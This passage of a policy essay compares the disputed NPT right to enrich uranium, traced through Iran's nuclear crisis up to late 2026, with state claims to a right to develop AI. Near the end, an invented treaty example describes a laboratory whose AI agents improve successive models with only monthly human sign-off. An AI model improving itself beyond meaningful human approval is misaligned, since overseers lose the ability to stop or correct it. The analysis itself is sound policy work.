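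In another clause, the parties agreed that the deal's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state" or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The Security Council repeated the clause in resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA on 20 July 2015. As a result, Saudi Arabia could not cite the deal as proof that every NPT party may enrich to 3.67%, nor could suppliers cite it as proof that no party may go higher. The clause also makes the JCPOA nearly useless as evidence of how the parties interpret Article IV, which was presumably its purpose.

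Rouhani's government presented the JCPOA at home as international acceptance of the nuclear programme and the end of the Council's sanctions. President Barack Obama told Americans that the deal cut off every path to a bomb and relied on verification rather than trust. Neither account depended on Article IV. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the deal a historic mistake.

### From 3.67% to 60%

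President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. At the time, the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the deal. In his speech Trump objected that the JCPOA let Iran continue to enrich and called its time limits "totally unacceptable". He therefore objected largely to what Iran would be free to do later, even if it complied. He also complained about Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, which the deal did not cover.

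Iran stayed within the limits for another year. It exceeded the cap in July 2019, at first enriching to about 4.5%, and declared in January 2020 that it would observe no operational limits. That December, days after a leading nuclear scientist was killed, parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich to 20%. In April 2021, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60%.

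Iran justified these steps mainly by citing the deal itself. In paragraph 26 of the JCPOA, it had stated that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". That is a respectable argument for ignoring the 3.67% cap, because a party need not keep its side of a bargain when the other side has abandoned its own. It does not explain enriching uranium to 60%, for which Iran had no evident civilian use. President Joe Biden's government negotiated with Iran in 2021 and 2022 to restore the deal but failed.

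### The strikes of June 2025

Trump reopened talks with Iran in April 2025. According to an Iranian news outlet, Iran offered to return temporarily to 3.67% enrichment in exchange for frozen assets and permission to sell oil. Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, suggested in a television interview on 14 April that Iran did not need to enrich above 3.67%, but the next day he wrote that it must "stop and eliminate" enrichment. By May he was ruling out even 1%.

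The difference between enriching to 3.67% and not enriching at all is technically smaller than the difference between 3.67% and 60%, but it was harder to resolve. Negotiators can compromise on the level of enrichment or how long limits last, but they cannot easily compromise when one side demands on principle that enrichment end and the other regards it as a right. The unsettled meaning of Article IV did the most harm to the talks on this point.

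On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. Rudaw reports that the board concluded Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and had repeatedly failed to explain uranium traces credibly. Much of the activity was decades old. The agency also estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

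Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. It struck enrichment and conversion facilities and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

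### Are the UN resolutions back in force?

When the Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in 2015, it ended its earlier resolutions on Iran, including the demand to suspend enrichment, but gave the parties a way to bring them back. Any "JCPOA participant State" could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the old resolutions terminated, they would apply again as before. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, one government could restore the demand. This mechanism, which diplomats called "snapback", would expire on 18 October 2025 under resolution 2231.

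The United States had tried to restore the old Security Council resolutions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, but 13 of the Council's 15 members refused to treat it as a participant. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the same process by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September only four members voted to keep the resolutions terminated, and a week later only four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension. Britain, France and Germany announced that the old resolutions had come back into force at the end of 27 September, New York time.

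Iran, Russia and China deny that the Council's earlier resolutions came back into force. They argue that the three European governments' notification was void because those governments had broken the JCPOA themselves and skipped its steps for resolving disputes. They say resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October and the Council has no remaining demands on Iran. The principle that a state may not profit from an agreement it has broken is serious, but the resolution's text favours the Europeans, because the Council made the mechanism depend on what a participant believes and did not require that participant to have complied itself. Iran's breaches of the limits by 2025 were also not in dispute, although Iran considered them justified.

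This second disagreement may matter more than the one over Article IV. If the resolutions are back in force, Iran has had a binding duty since September 2025 to suspend all enrichment, whatever the NPT preserves. If they are not, its freedom to enrich again depends on the NPT and its safeguards agreement. A lawyer advising another government on whether Iran may enrich uranium today would have to begin with the snapback dispute. Apart from the Council, nobody has the authority to settle that dispute either. The Council could do so with a new resolution, but its permanent members are on opposite sides.

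The IAEA's board has acted as though the Security Council resolutions were back in force. In its November 2025 resolution (IAEA, 2025), it asked for reporting on Iran's safeguards agreement and on "relevant UNSC resolutions". In the preamble, it reaffirmed the inalienable right under Article IV, much as it had when it found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. After twenty years of dispute, the board was no more specific about what that right covers.

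### The war and the memorandum

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026 and were still negotiating when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February (Davenport, *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, 2026). The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. When talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

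On 17 June Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the Islamabad Memorandum. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces it in full, and Axios' *READ* (2026) transcribes a version with the same terms that an American official read to reporters. The two governments declared the war over and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons. Both governments agreed that Iran's enriched stockpile would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision, and that Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was in the meantime.

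On enrichment, they agreed only to "discuss the issue", along with other matters relating to Iran's "nuclear needs". The memorandum mentions neither a nuclear right nor the NPT. In 2013 and 2015, the powers had at least referred to Iran's right to nuclear energy. The word "needs" might suit the American side better than "right", because the Americans can argue that Iran needs no enrichment if others supply its fuel. But Iran can answer that it needs a supply that others cannot cut off.

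The memorandum also bears on the snapback dispute. In paragraph 7 the United States agreed to end all sanctions on Iran, "including the United Nations Security Council resolutions". It would be odd for Iran to seek this if no resolutions were in force, although it might have wanted the commitment as a precaution. The United States cannot end the resolutions by itself, which is presumably one reason the two governments planned to have a binding Council resolution endorse the final deal.

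For a few weeks the two sides seemed to be returning to the method of 2013. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that Trump suggested on 14 June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, and that Iran was open to a shorter one. A suspension lets both governments keep their positions on the right to enrich, since Iran can describe it as a temporary choice not to exercise that right, as it did in 2003. They still disagreed about the diluted uranium, which Trump apparently wanted shipped abroad and Iran wanted to keep. Netanyahu, who did not consider Israel bound by the memorandum, said that Iran must give up its whole nuclear programme.

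The negotiators made little progress. After the first round in Switzerland, Vice President JD Vance reported good progress on nuclear matters, while Iran's foreign ministry said the two sides had not discussed details. American and Iranian forces clashed again within two weeks of the signing, after the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after further Iranian attacks on commercial vessels. The cause was a dispute over who controls the strait, not a failure to agree on centrifuges. China Daily's *UN chief calls on US, Iran to return to talks* (2026) notes that the interim deal was close to expiring by 14 August. In September the two countries were trading strikes on shipping.

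### Iran before the Security Council again

The IAEA's board adopted another resolution critical of Iran in June 2026, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*. On 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). China, Russia and Niger voted against both resolutions.

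The board complained that Iran had still not explained uranium particles found at undeclared locations and that inspectors lacked information about its stocks, including the uranium enriched to 60%. Xinhua reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed any "non-compliance" on the American and Israeli attacks. This is a fair explanation for the missing information about stocks, since a government at war has reasons not to tell inspectors where its uranium is, particularly if it suspects that the attackers will find out. But the attacks cannot explain Iran's failure to account for the particles, which inspectors had found and asked about years before June 2025.

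In 2006, a report to the Security Council led within months to a binding demand, which China and Russia supported. But they opposed the 2026 report and can veto anything that follows from it. Governments could therefore no longer use the Council to bypass Article IV, except through the disputed return of its old resolutions.

By early December the two sides had moved further apart on enrichment. The United States was resisting any deal that did not end enrichment and remove the stockpile from Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. Iran insisted that its right to enrich be recognized. Its first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, had responded to the September vote by saying that the nation "stands firm on its legal rights". Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said in Doha on 5 December that Iran was ready for either diplomacy or a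 new war. Carrión (2026), in *Guterres propone permitir a Irán enriquecer uranio*, reports from the same meeting that Qatar, one of the mediators, admitted its efforts had at times stalled.

### The debate about leaving the NPT

In March 2026, weeks after the war began, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT. In September parliament took up a "triple-urgency" version, which would shorten the usual procedure. Araghchi said in Doha that the treaty had failed to protect Iran and that the attacks on its nuclear sites had caused the debate about leaving. Iran was still a party in early December.

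Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. If Iran withdrew, it would presumably cite the bombing of facilities under safeguards. Its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as it remains a party, so inspectors would lose their main legal basis for returning. Withdrawal would also end Iran's duty under Article II not to build nuclear weapons.

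Leaving the NPT would weaken Iran's claim to an inalienable right to enrich, because Article IV preserves that right for "all the Parties to the Treaty". Outside the treaty, Iran would have to rely on the general freedom of states, or on Joyner's argument that the right has become customary law. Withdrawal also wouldn't end a Security Council demand, if one is in force, since Iran would still be a UN member. The withdrawal bill is probably more useful to Iran as a threat. Iran can use it to remind other governments that they could lose inspections altogether, and it gives Iranian politicians who want a bomb a route towards one that looks lawful.

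### Guterres and a limit that is not in the treaty

At the Doha Forum on 5 December, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and that the United States accept Iran's right to enrich uranium under inspection. He added that the NPT limits the level of enrichment, but published quotations of his figure differ. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on *The Guardian*, quotes him as saying that "countries have the right to enrich for civilian purposes up to 3.75%". An Al Jazeera article, republished by Grenada Chronicle as *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), quotes him as saying "three point something percent".

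He was wrong in either case, because the NPT contains no figure. He was probably thinking of the 3.67% limit in the JCPOA. If so, he treated a temporary limit on Iran as a permanent rule for all 191 parties to the NPT, which the JCPOA's clause on precedents was meant to prevent. His claim that the treaty gives a right to enrich is also disputed. A secretary-general has no authority to interpret the NPT, so his remark had no legal effect.

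Iranian officials and media welcomed half of what Guterres said. On the day of the speech, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV ran the headline *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026). A day later, Iran's mission in Vienna told him that the treaty sets no limits on enrichment for peaceful purposes. Its examples were enrichment to 20% for medical and industrial isotopes and to more than 20% for naval propulsion.

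The mission's second example is doubtful because Jonas and Braunstein do not count naval reactor fuel as a peaceful purpose. According to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), the mission also maintained that neither the NPT nor any other binding international instrument caps enrichment at 3%. That is literally true, but if the Security Council's resolutions are back in force, Iran may not enrich uranium at all.

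### How much did the unsettled reading contribute?

The disagreement over Article IV did not cause the war by itself, and it was probably not the main cause. If a court had ruled in 2005 that NPT parties may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, the IAEA's board would still have found Iran in non-compliance, because its finding concerned concealment. The Security Council could still have demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Israel, which never joined the NPT, would still have regarded an Iranian enrichment industry as a danger to its existence, and a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% would have alarmed it just as much.

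If the court had ruled that the treaty gives no right to enrich, Iran would have lost an argument that carried weight with the Non-Aligned Movement, but it might well have gone on enriching. It ignored binding Council resolutions for years, at great economic cost, and treated the programme as a matter of national pride and security. It could also have left the treaty.

Regional security explains more of the conflict than the dispute over Article IV does. *The U.S.-Iran MoU* (Lincy and Caves, 2026) lists the aims that the American government announced at the start of the war. Besides ending the nuclear programme, the government wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, change its leadership and make the region more stable. An agreed reading of Article IV would have achieved none of these. The decision to attack did not depend on the treaty either. The UN Charter's rules on the use of force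 still protect a state that enriches uranium without a right to, so even full acceptance of the American reading of Article IV would not have made the strikes lawful.

Domestic politics mattered most when an arrangement broke down. The JCPOA survived nearly three years of disagreement about the right to enrich, until a new US president withdrew from it. Iran's parliament pushed the government towards higher enrichment in 2020 and away from inspections in 2025, each time after an attack that made compromise look weak.

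Still, the disagreement over Article IV contributed in at least two ways. It made negotiation harder whenever the parties moved from how much Iran could enrich to whether it had a right to enrich at all. In 2005, and again from 2025, the other side wanted Iran to stop enriching while Iran wanted recognition of a right to enrich, and in neither period did they find a level of enrichment that satisfied both. This obstacle was not decisive, because the same governments reached agreements in 2013 and 2015 without changing their legal views, once the United States stopped insisting on zero enrichment.

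Iran would accept the JCPOA's special limits only if they were temporary and left it afterwards with the same freedom as other non-nuclear-weapon states. American critics of the deal could not accept that the limits would end, and Trump gave this as a reason for leaving. A clearer treaty might not have helped. The critics would have liked the deal even less if everyone had agreed that Iran would be free to enrich on an industrial scale after 2031, and Iran would have had little reason to sign if everyone had agreed that it would not. The treaty's vagueness allowed both governments to accept the JCPOA in 2015, but it left them without an agreed rule to fall back on when the United States withdrew.

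## Do states already claim a right to develop AI that could conflict with red lines?

China claims such a right. In 2022 it told the United Nations that all countries have an inalienable right to use science and technology for peaceful purposes, and it named AI among the fields where other states were restricting transfers. The UN General Assembly has adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on this right four times since 2021, though the 2021, 2022 and 2024 texts do not mention AI. Most other statements about access to AI express political principles or ask for help. Their sponsors mainly object to export controls, so the conflict with red lines is still largely potential.

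### Article IV without the nuclear energy

The first of these resolutions is the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). China proposed it with 26 other sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan and Cuba but not Iran (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). In the preamble, the Assembly recognised an "inalienable right of all States to participate in the fullest possible exchange" of technical information, materials and equipment for peaceful ends.

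The drafters rearranged wording that comes almost entirely from Article IV. In the NPT, "inalienable" describes the liberty in paragraph 1, while paragraph 2 gives the parties a plain "right to participate" in the exchange. The resolution applies the stronger word to the exchange, which nobody can take part in unless somebody else is willing to supply something, so the Assembly described a claim as an inalienable right.

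The drafters also left out the reference to nuclear energy, so the right covers any technology with a peaceful use. They gave the right to "all States", including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. And instead of requiring conformity with Articles I and II, they set a looser condition, that the exchange be "in accordance with relevant international obligations".

The UN General Assembly (2022) dropped even that condition from the sentence when it adopted a second resolution under the same title. It also replaced a warning against misusing "the goals of peaceful utilization" for proliferation with a warning against abusing "the right to peaceful uses". The right is still conditional, because the resolution leaves states' non-proliferation obligations intact, but a negotiator could copy the unqualified sentence into a treaty.

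By November 2024, the draft before the UN General Assembly (2024) also referred to "the equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses". It encouraged governments to consider "formulating guiding principles", which would be a first step towards turning a recurring complaint into agreed rules.

These texts assert a right in legal language but do not create one, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and the right appears only in the preamble. The operative paragraphs urge states not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", which adds nothing to their existing obligations. An exporter that has never promised to sell anyone advanced chips can therefore keep its restrictions without going against the resolution's operative text.

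### Who voted against it

The UN General Assembly adopted the 2021 resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly voting record, 2021). In November 2024 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the third version by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions. Support had evidently grown while the number of votes against stayed the same, although a plenary vote and a committee vote are not strictly comparable.

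The 53 opponents in 2024 included the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and every other member of the European Union. Several of these countries make the advanced chips that AI developers most need, or the machines for making them. Their opposition is strong evidence against any argument that the right has become customary law, since the states that would have to supply the technology have refused each time to accept it. Joyner could at least point out that no state disputes the text of Article IV(1), but states do dispute the text asserting this right.

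The committee also voted separately on a paragraph criticizing "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" and attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. It kept the paragraph by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. India voted against the paragraph and abstained on the resolution as a whole. Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Iran abstained on the paragraph and then voted for the resolution.

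Iran's abstention is surprising, given how often it attacks export controls. It may have disliked the word "undue", which implies that some restrictions are proper.

The Assembly adopted the fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. A month earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had said that the draft called for upholding developing countries' lawful right to peaceful use of technology and urged states to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

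### How AI came into it

The 2021 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the UN Secretary-General (2022) published the replies. China made the clearest claim to a legal right that extends to AI. It wrote that peaceful use of science and technology, and cooperation on it, are "inalienable rights of all countries conferred by international law". It then accused "certain States" of excessively restricting or blocking technology transfers in AI, semiconductors, nuclear energy and several other fields.

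China cited the NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons as the source of the right. Each treaty protects peaceful uses only in its own field, and does so alongside a prohibition. None of them deals with AI as such, so they don't establish a right to develop it, although they show that many governments have accepted this kind of clause before.

China would do better to rely on the Lotus principle, which holds that states may do whatever international law doesn't prohibit. No global treaty prohibits developing AI, so China is already free to develop it. But China's reply was mostly about access to American chips, which this freedom doesn't provide.

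Australia said in its own reply that the resolution's premise was wrong. It chairs the Australia Group, an informal body of states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. It said there was no evidence that such groups had ever caused a state to refuse a peaceful export, and that members turn down a sale only where they see an unacceptable risk that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. Canada added that export controls help states meet duties under treaties and Security Council resolution 1540. Germany said the resolution would undermine the non-proliferation system.

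These answers are persuasive about controls on the ingredients of nerve gas but less so about controls on AI chips. The groups they defend were set up to stop the spread of particular weapons, while American chip controls have wider aims, such as slowing a rival's military modernisation.

Australia also argued that the resolution would erode each state's sovereign right to regulate its own exports. Both sides were appealing to sovereignty, one to defend the freedom to obtain technology and the other to defend the freedom to withhold it. China conceded much of Australia's point, writing that the right to peaceful uses does not prejudice "the exercise of their national sovereignty over export controls" and asking states to abolish only "excessive and unreasonable restrictions". This makes the inalienable right similar to Joyner's test for nuclear suppliers, under which they may refuse to sell,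 but not arbitrarily.

Other replies suggest how governments would use such a right if a treaty contained one. Cuba wrote that the dual-use nature of a technology should not by itself hinder exchange "in any way". It listed computing among the goods that the American embargo kept from it, and estimated that its chemical industry's difficulty in buying powerful computer hardware had caused $300,000 in losses. Egypt wrote mostly about nuclear energy. It quoted Article IV(1) only as far as "without discrimination", leaving out the reference to Articles I and II, as Iran did in 2026. It also said that any decision amounting to a reinterpretation or restriction of the right "must be resisted".

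China now openly connects the resolution with AI. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the December 2026 vote. He began with the rapid development of AI and other new technologies and the widening gap between North and South, then said that nobody supports building a technological "iron curtain" through the abuse of export controls. This is China's account of its resolution's purpose. It is not a term of the resolution, and not all the states that voted for the text have adopted it.

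### Principles and requests for help

Other documents deal with AI directly but make weaker claims. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 comes closest to Article IV(1) because it concerns developing and using the technology, not just trading in it. The initiative declares that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". "Should have" expresses a political principle, not a claim that international law already provides these rights.

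In the same initiative, China also called for AI always to remain under human control. It did not explain whether this requirement or the right to develop AI should prevail if a state developed a system that nobody could reliably control and described its purpose as peaceful. The NPT's negotiators left the relationship between Articles II and IV similarly unresolved, and governments have argued over it ever since.

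The General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which China also led, is mainly a request for help. Governments agreed to cooperate so that developing countries could acquire the skills, infrastructure and access they lack. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The United States and its allies had voted against an inalienable right to technology in general but accepted this request for cooperation on AI, which suggests that wealthy states find it easier to promise help than to acknowledge a right to it.

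In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, issued a statement on AI governance. They linked access to AI with development and with "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's authority over its own data, networks and rules. This too is a statement of political principle. It would be most relevant to a red line that required foreign inspectors in a country's data centres, because a government could cite digital sovereignty to oppose the inspectors without mentioning a right to develop AI.

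The Non-Aligned Movement's objections to undue restrictions on peaceful uses predate its statements on AI. China noted in its 2022 reply that the outcome document of every summit since 1998 has included such objections.

In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The draft backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly had created both to promote development and narrow digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

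RAPSI, a Russian news agency, reports that the draft also calls for technology transfer and stronger digital sovereignty. Critics had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages, and that some states still opposed prioritizing aid for developing countries.

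He was more combative in Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), where he said the supporting countries did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future. Sputnik is Russian state media, and both reports rely on him for the other side's motives. As these outlets describe it, the draft combines the principle that a few states and firms should not monopolise AI with a request for technology. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December.

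Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026) adds that the draft excludes military applications. States could not use a claim confined to civilian AI against a ban on AI in weapons, but they could use it against the several proposed red lines that would ban dangerous kinds of civilian systems.

### What the proposed limits prohibit

Existing and proposed limits on AI differ in whether they bind anyone and whether they prohibit anything:

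| Text | Date | Binding? | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it once it is in force | No listed use; parties must assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Yes, as EU law | Listed practices, such as social scoring |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | No | Nothing itself; asks governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 |
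| UN First Committee text on nuclear command | 2025 | No | "Demands" human control of nuclear command systems |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | No | Nothing |
| Guterres's proposal | November 2026 | No | Nothing yet; asks for a global framework within a year |

The Global Call, signed by more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, asked for an international agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026. It suggested that the agreement might prohibit handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, for example, or letting systems copy themselves without human control. As of early December 2026, governments had not concluded an agreement.

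On 23 November, António Guterres asked countries for a framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. A right to develop AI would conflict with little in either initiative.

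The text on nuclear command is the closest any UN body has come to stating a red line. The First Committee voted 118 to nine in favor, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which reproduces the wording. "Demands" is an unusually strong verb for the Assembly, but the text is still a non-binding recommendation.

The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, the United States also opposed a broader text on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said the broader text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology".

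That explanation contains no claim to an inalienable right. A country that already leads in AI does not need other states to share the technology, and it can resist a red line by declining to agree to one. Such a refusal is probably a bigger obstacle to getting a binding limit soon than the peaceful-uses resolutions are, because China and its co-sponsors want technology and might accept limits in return for it, as many non-nuclear-weapon states did in 1968.

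### Export controls on chips and models

While these texts were going through the UN, the main suppliers tightened their own rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres to run American chips they could not import.

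The American rule restricts suppliers, like the conditions that the Nuclear Suppliers Group places on enrichment technology. It does not require China to stop developing AI, and a Chinese company that trains a model on Chinese chips does not violate it. Unlike the group's guidelines, it is enforceable law written by a single government.

In its 2022 reply, China described earlier American measures as "long-arm jurisdiction" and an attempt at "technological decoupling". It also accused certain states of trying to rebuild COCOM, the committee through which Western governments withheld technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. These complaints about a supplier's conduct would count as legal objections only if the supplier had a duty to sell, and the peaceful-uses resolutions do not create one.

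On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions, publishing a draft list of 23 AI technologies that would need export approval, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and lets foreigners use Chinese AI through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

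About two weeks later, the First Committee approved China's resolution against undue restrictions. China can defend both positions because it has always accepted that states may control their exports. But Australia and Canada also gave preventing misuse as the reason for their controls, and China would have trouble explaining why its judgement of the risk should be final when theirs is not. Its rules would also apply to buyers in the developing countries whose right to technology it says it defends.

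### How close is the resemblance to Article IV?

The debate over AI uses nearly the same vocabulary as the one over nuclear technology, and much of the politics is the same. Buyers complain of discrimination, suppliers cite security, and nobody has defined "peaceful". The legal position is different. Article IV(1) is a savings clause, and it matters because Articles I and II take away some freedoms and governments disagree about which ones remain. No global treaty has yet taken away any freedom to develop AI, so a state doesn't need a savings clause to preserve its freedom to build a more capable model.

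The claimed right to develop AI conflicts little with many of the proposed red lines. China and Russia object mainly to being refused chips and know-how, whereas those red lines concern what an AI system may do or be used for. A government could consistently demand more chips and accept a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. A treaty that limited computing power or model capability would create a serious conflict, because it would restrict development itself, including for purposes that the developing state considers peaceful.

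The two binding texts do not pair a red line with a protected right either. The EU AI Act prohibits specific practices, but it is the law of one bloc and gives no state a right to develop the technology. The Council of Europe's convention leaves most research and development outside its scope until a system is ready for use. This gives developers some freedom, but the convention does not call it a right, and it has no list of banned uses that such a right could limit.

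No binding AI treaty appears to combine a red line with a protected right to develop AI. Negotiators drafting such a treaty could still borrow a sentence about an inalienable right from a text that 102 governments supported and 53 opposed in 2024.

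## How could an AI red line avoid the same dispute?

Negotiators could avoid most of the dispute by defining the banned conduct precisely and giving someone the power to apply the definition. The NPT does neither, so governments can argue about everything between a research reactor and a bomb. An AI treaty that paired a general ban with a general right would leave the same gap.

### An invented treaty and an invented laboratory

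The treaty, the laboratory and the figures in this example are all invented. Suppose that governments agree on two articles:

- Article 1: No party shall develop, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to develop, AI systems that improve themselves without human approval.
- Article 2: Nothing in this treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the right of all parties to develop AI for peaceful purposes in conformity with Article 1.

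Article 2 copies the form of the NPT's Article IV(1). Article 1 addresses a danger that AI companies themselves describe. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds something better still.

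A state laboratory in a country that has joined the treaty makes medical models that read scans and suggest diagnoses. It hands most of its research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents propose and test changes to the training method, then use the ones that work to train the next version of the model. In a typical month they test 400 changes and produce six versions, each built with what the agents learned from the one before. At the end of the month, three scientists read a summary and sign a form approving the work. A neighbouring government complains that the laboratory has broken Article 1.

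### How each bloc would read it

States that want wider access to AI would defend the laboratory much as the Non-Aligned Movement defends enrichment. They would argue that diagnosing disease is peaceful, that a right to "develop" AI doesn't exclude any method of developing it, and that the agents are improving a diagnostic model, not themselves. On their reading, three humans gave the approval that Article 1 requires, and the article doesn't specify how often approval is needed, so anyone who demands it for every version is adding a condition to the treaty.

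States that already lead in AI would start from the words "in conformity with Article 1". They would read approval as permission given in advance, and by the time the committee signs, five of the month's six versions have already produced a successor. They would also consider the research system that makes the medical models, as well as the models themselves. Agents that can improve a scan reader could probably improve a general-purpose model, or the agents themselves, much as a centrifuge can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. These states would conclude that Article 2 does not give anyone a right to automate AI research.

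The text doesn't settle which of these readings is correct. "Themselves" includes the laboratory if the "system" is the whole arrangement of agents and models, but not if it is a single model. "Approval" usually comes before the act, but it can also come afterwards, as when a manager signs off expenses once a month.

The treaty's purpose helps a little more. Article 1 presumably exists so that a person can stop the process before it goes wrong, and a monthly signature on finished work is a poor way to achieve that. But an interpreter can't infer from this purpose whether people must approve each of the 400 changes, each of the six versions or the research programme as a whole. If the preamble also promised to spread the benefits of medical AI, the laboratory's government would cite that promise.

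Practice would be little help in interpreting an AI treaty for years. A new treaty has none, and later practice shows agreement only if governments know about it and accept it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the complaint that the world can't see what happens inside AI laboratories. It also describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. A leading AI state that insisted on advance approval of every version would have to impose that requirement on its own companies or explain why not, as the United States has to explain why it accepts enrichment in Japan.

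Article 2 barely affects the legal answer. It protects the laboratory's work only if that work is "in conformity with Article 1", and the treaty doesn't forbid such work anyway. The article's effect is political, because it lets the government describe an argument about the word "approval" as an attack on its rights. Redrafting the right in Article 2 would therefore achieve little unless negotiators also redrafted the ban in Article 1.

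### What published treaty drafts say about peaceful use

The most detailed published draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains no general right to develop AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They modelled the preamble on the NPT's and kept its language about benefits, but left out the inalienable right. Instead, the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems".

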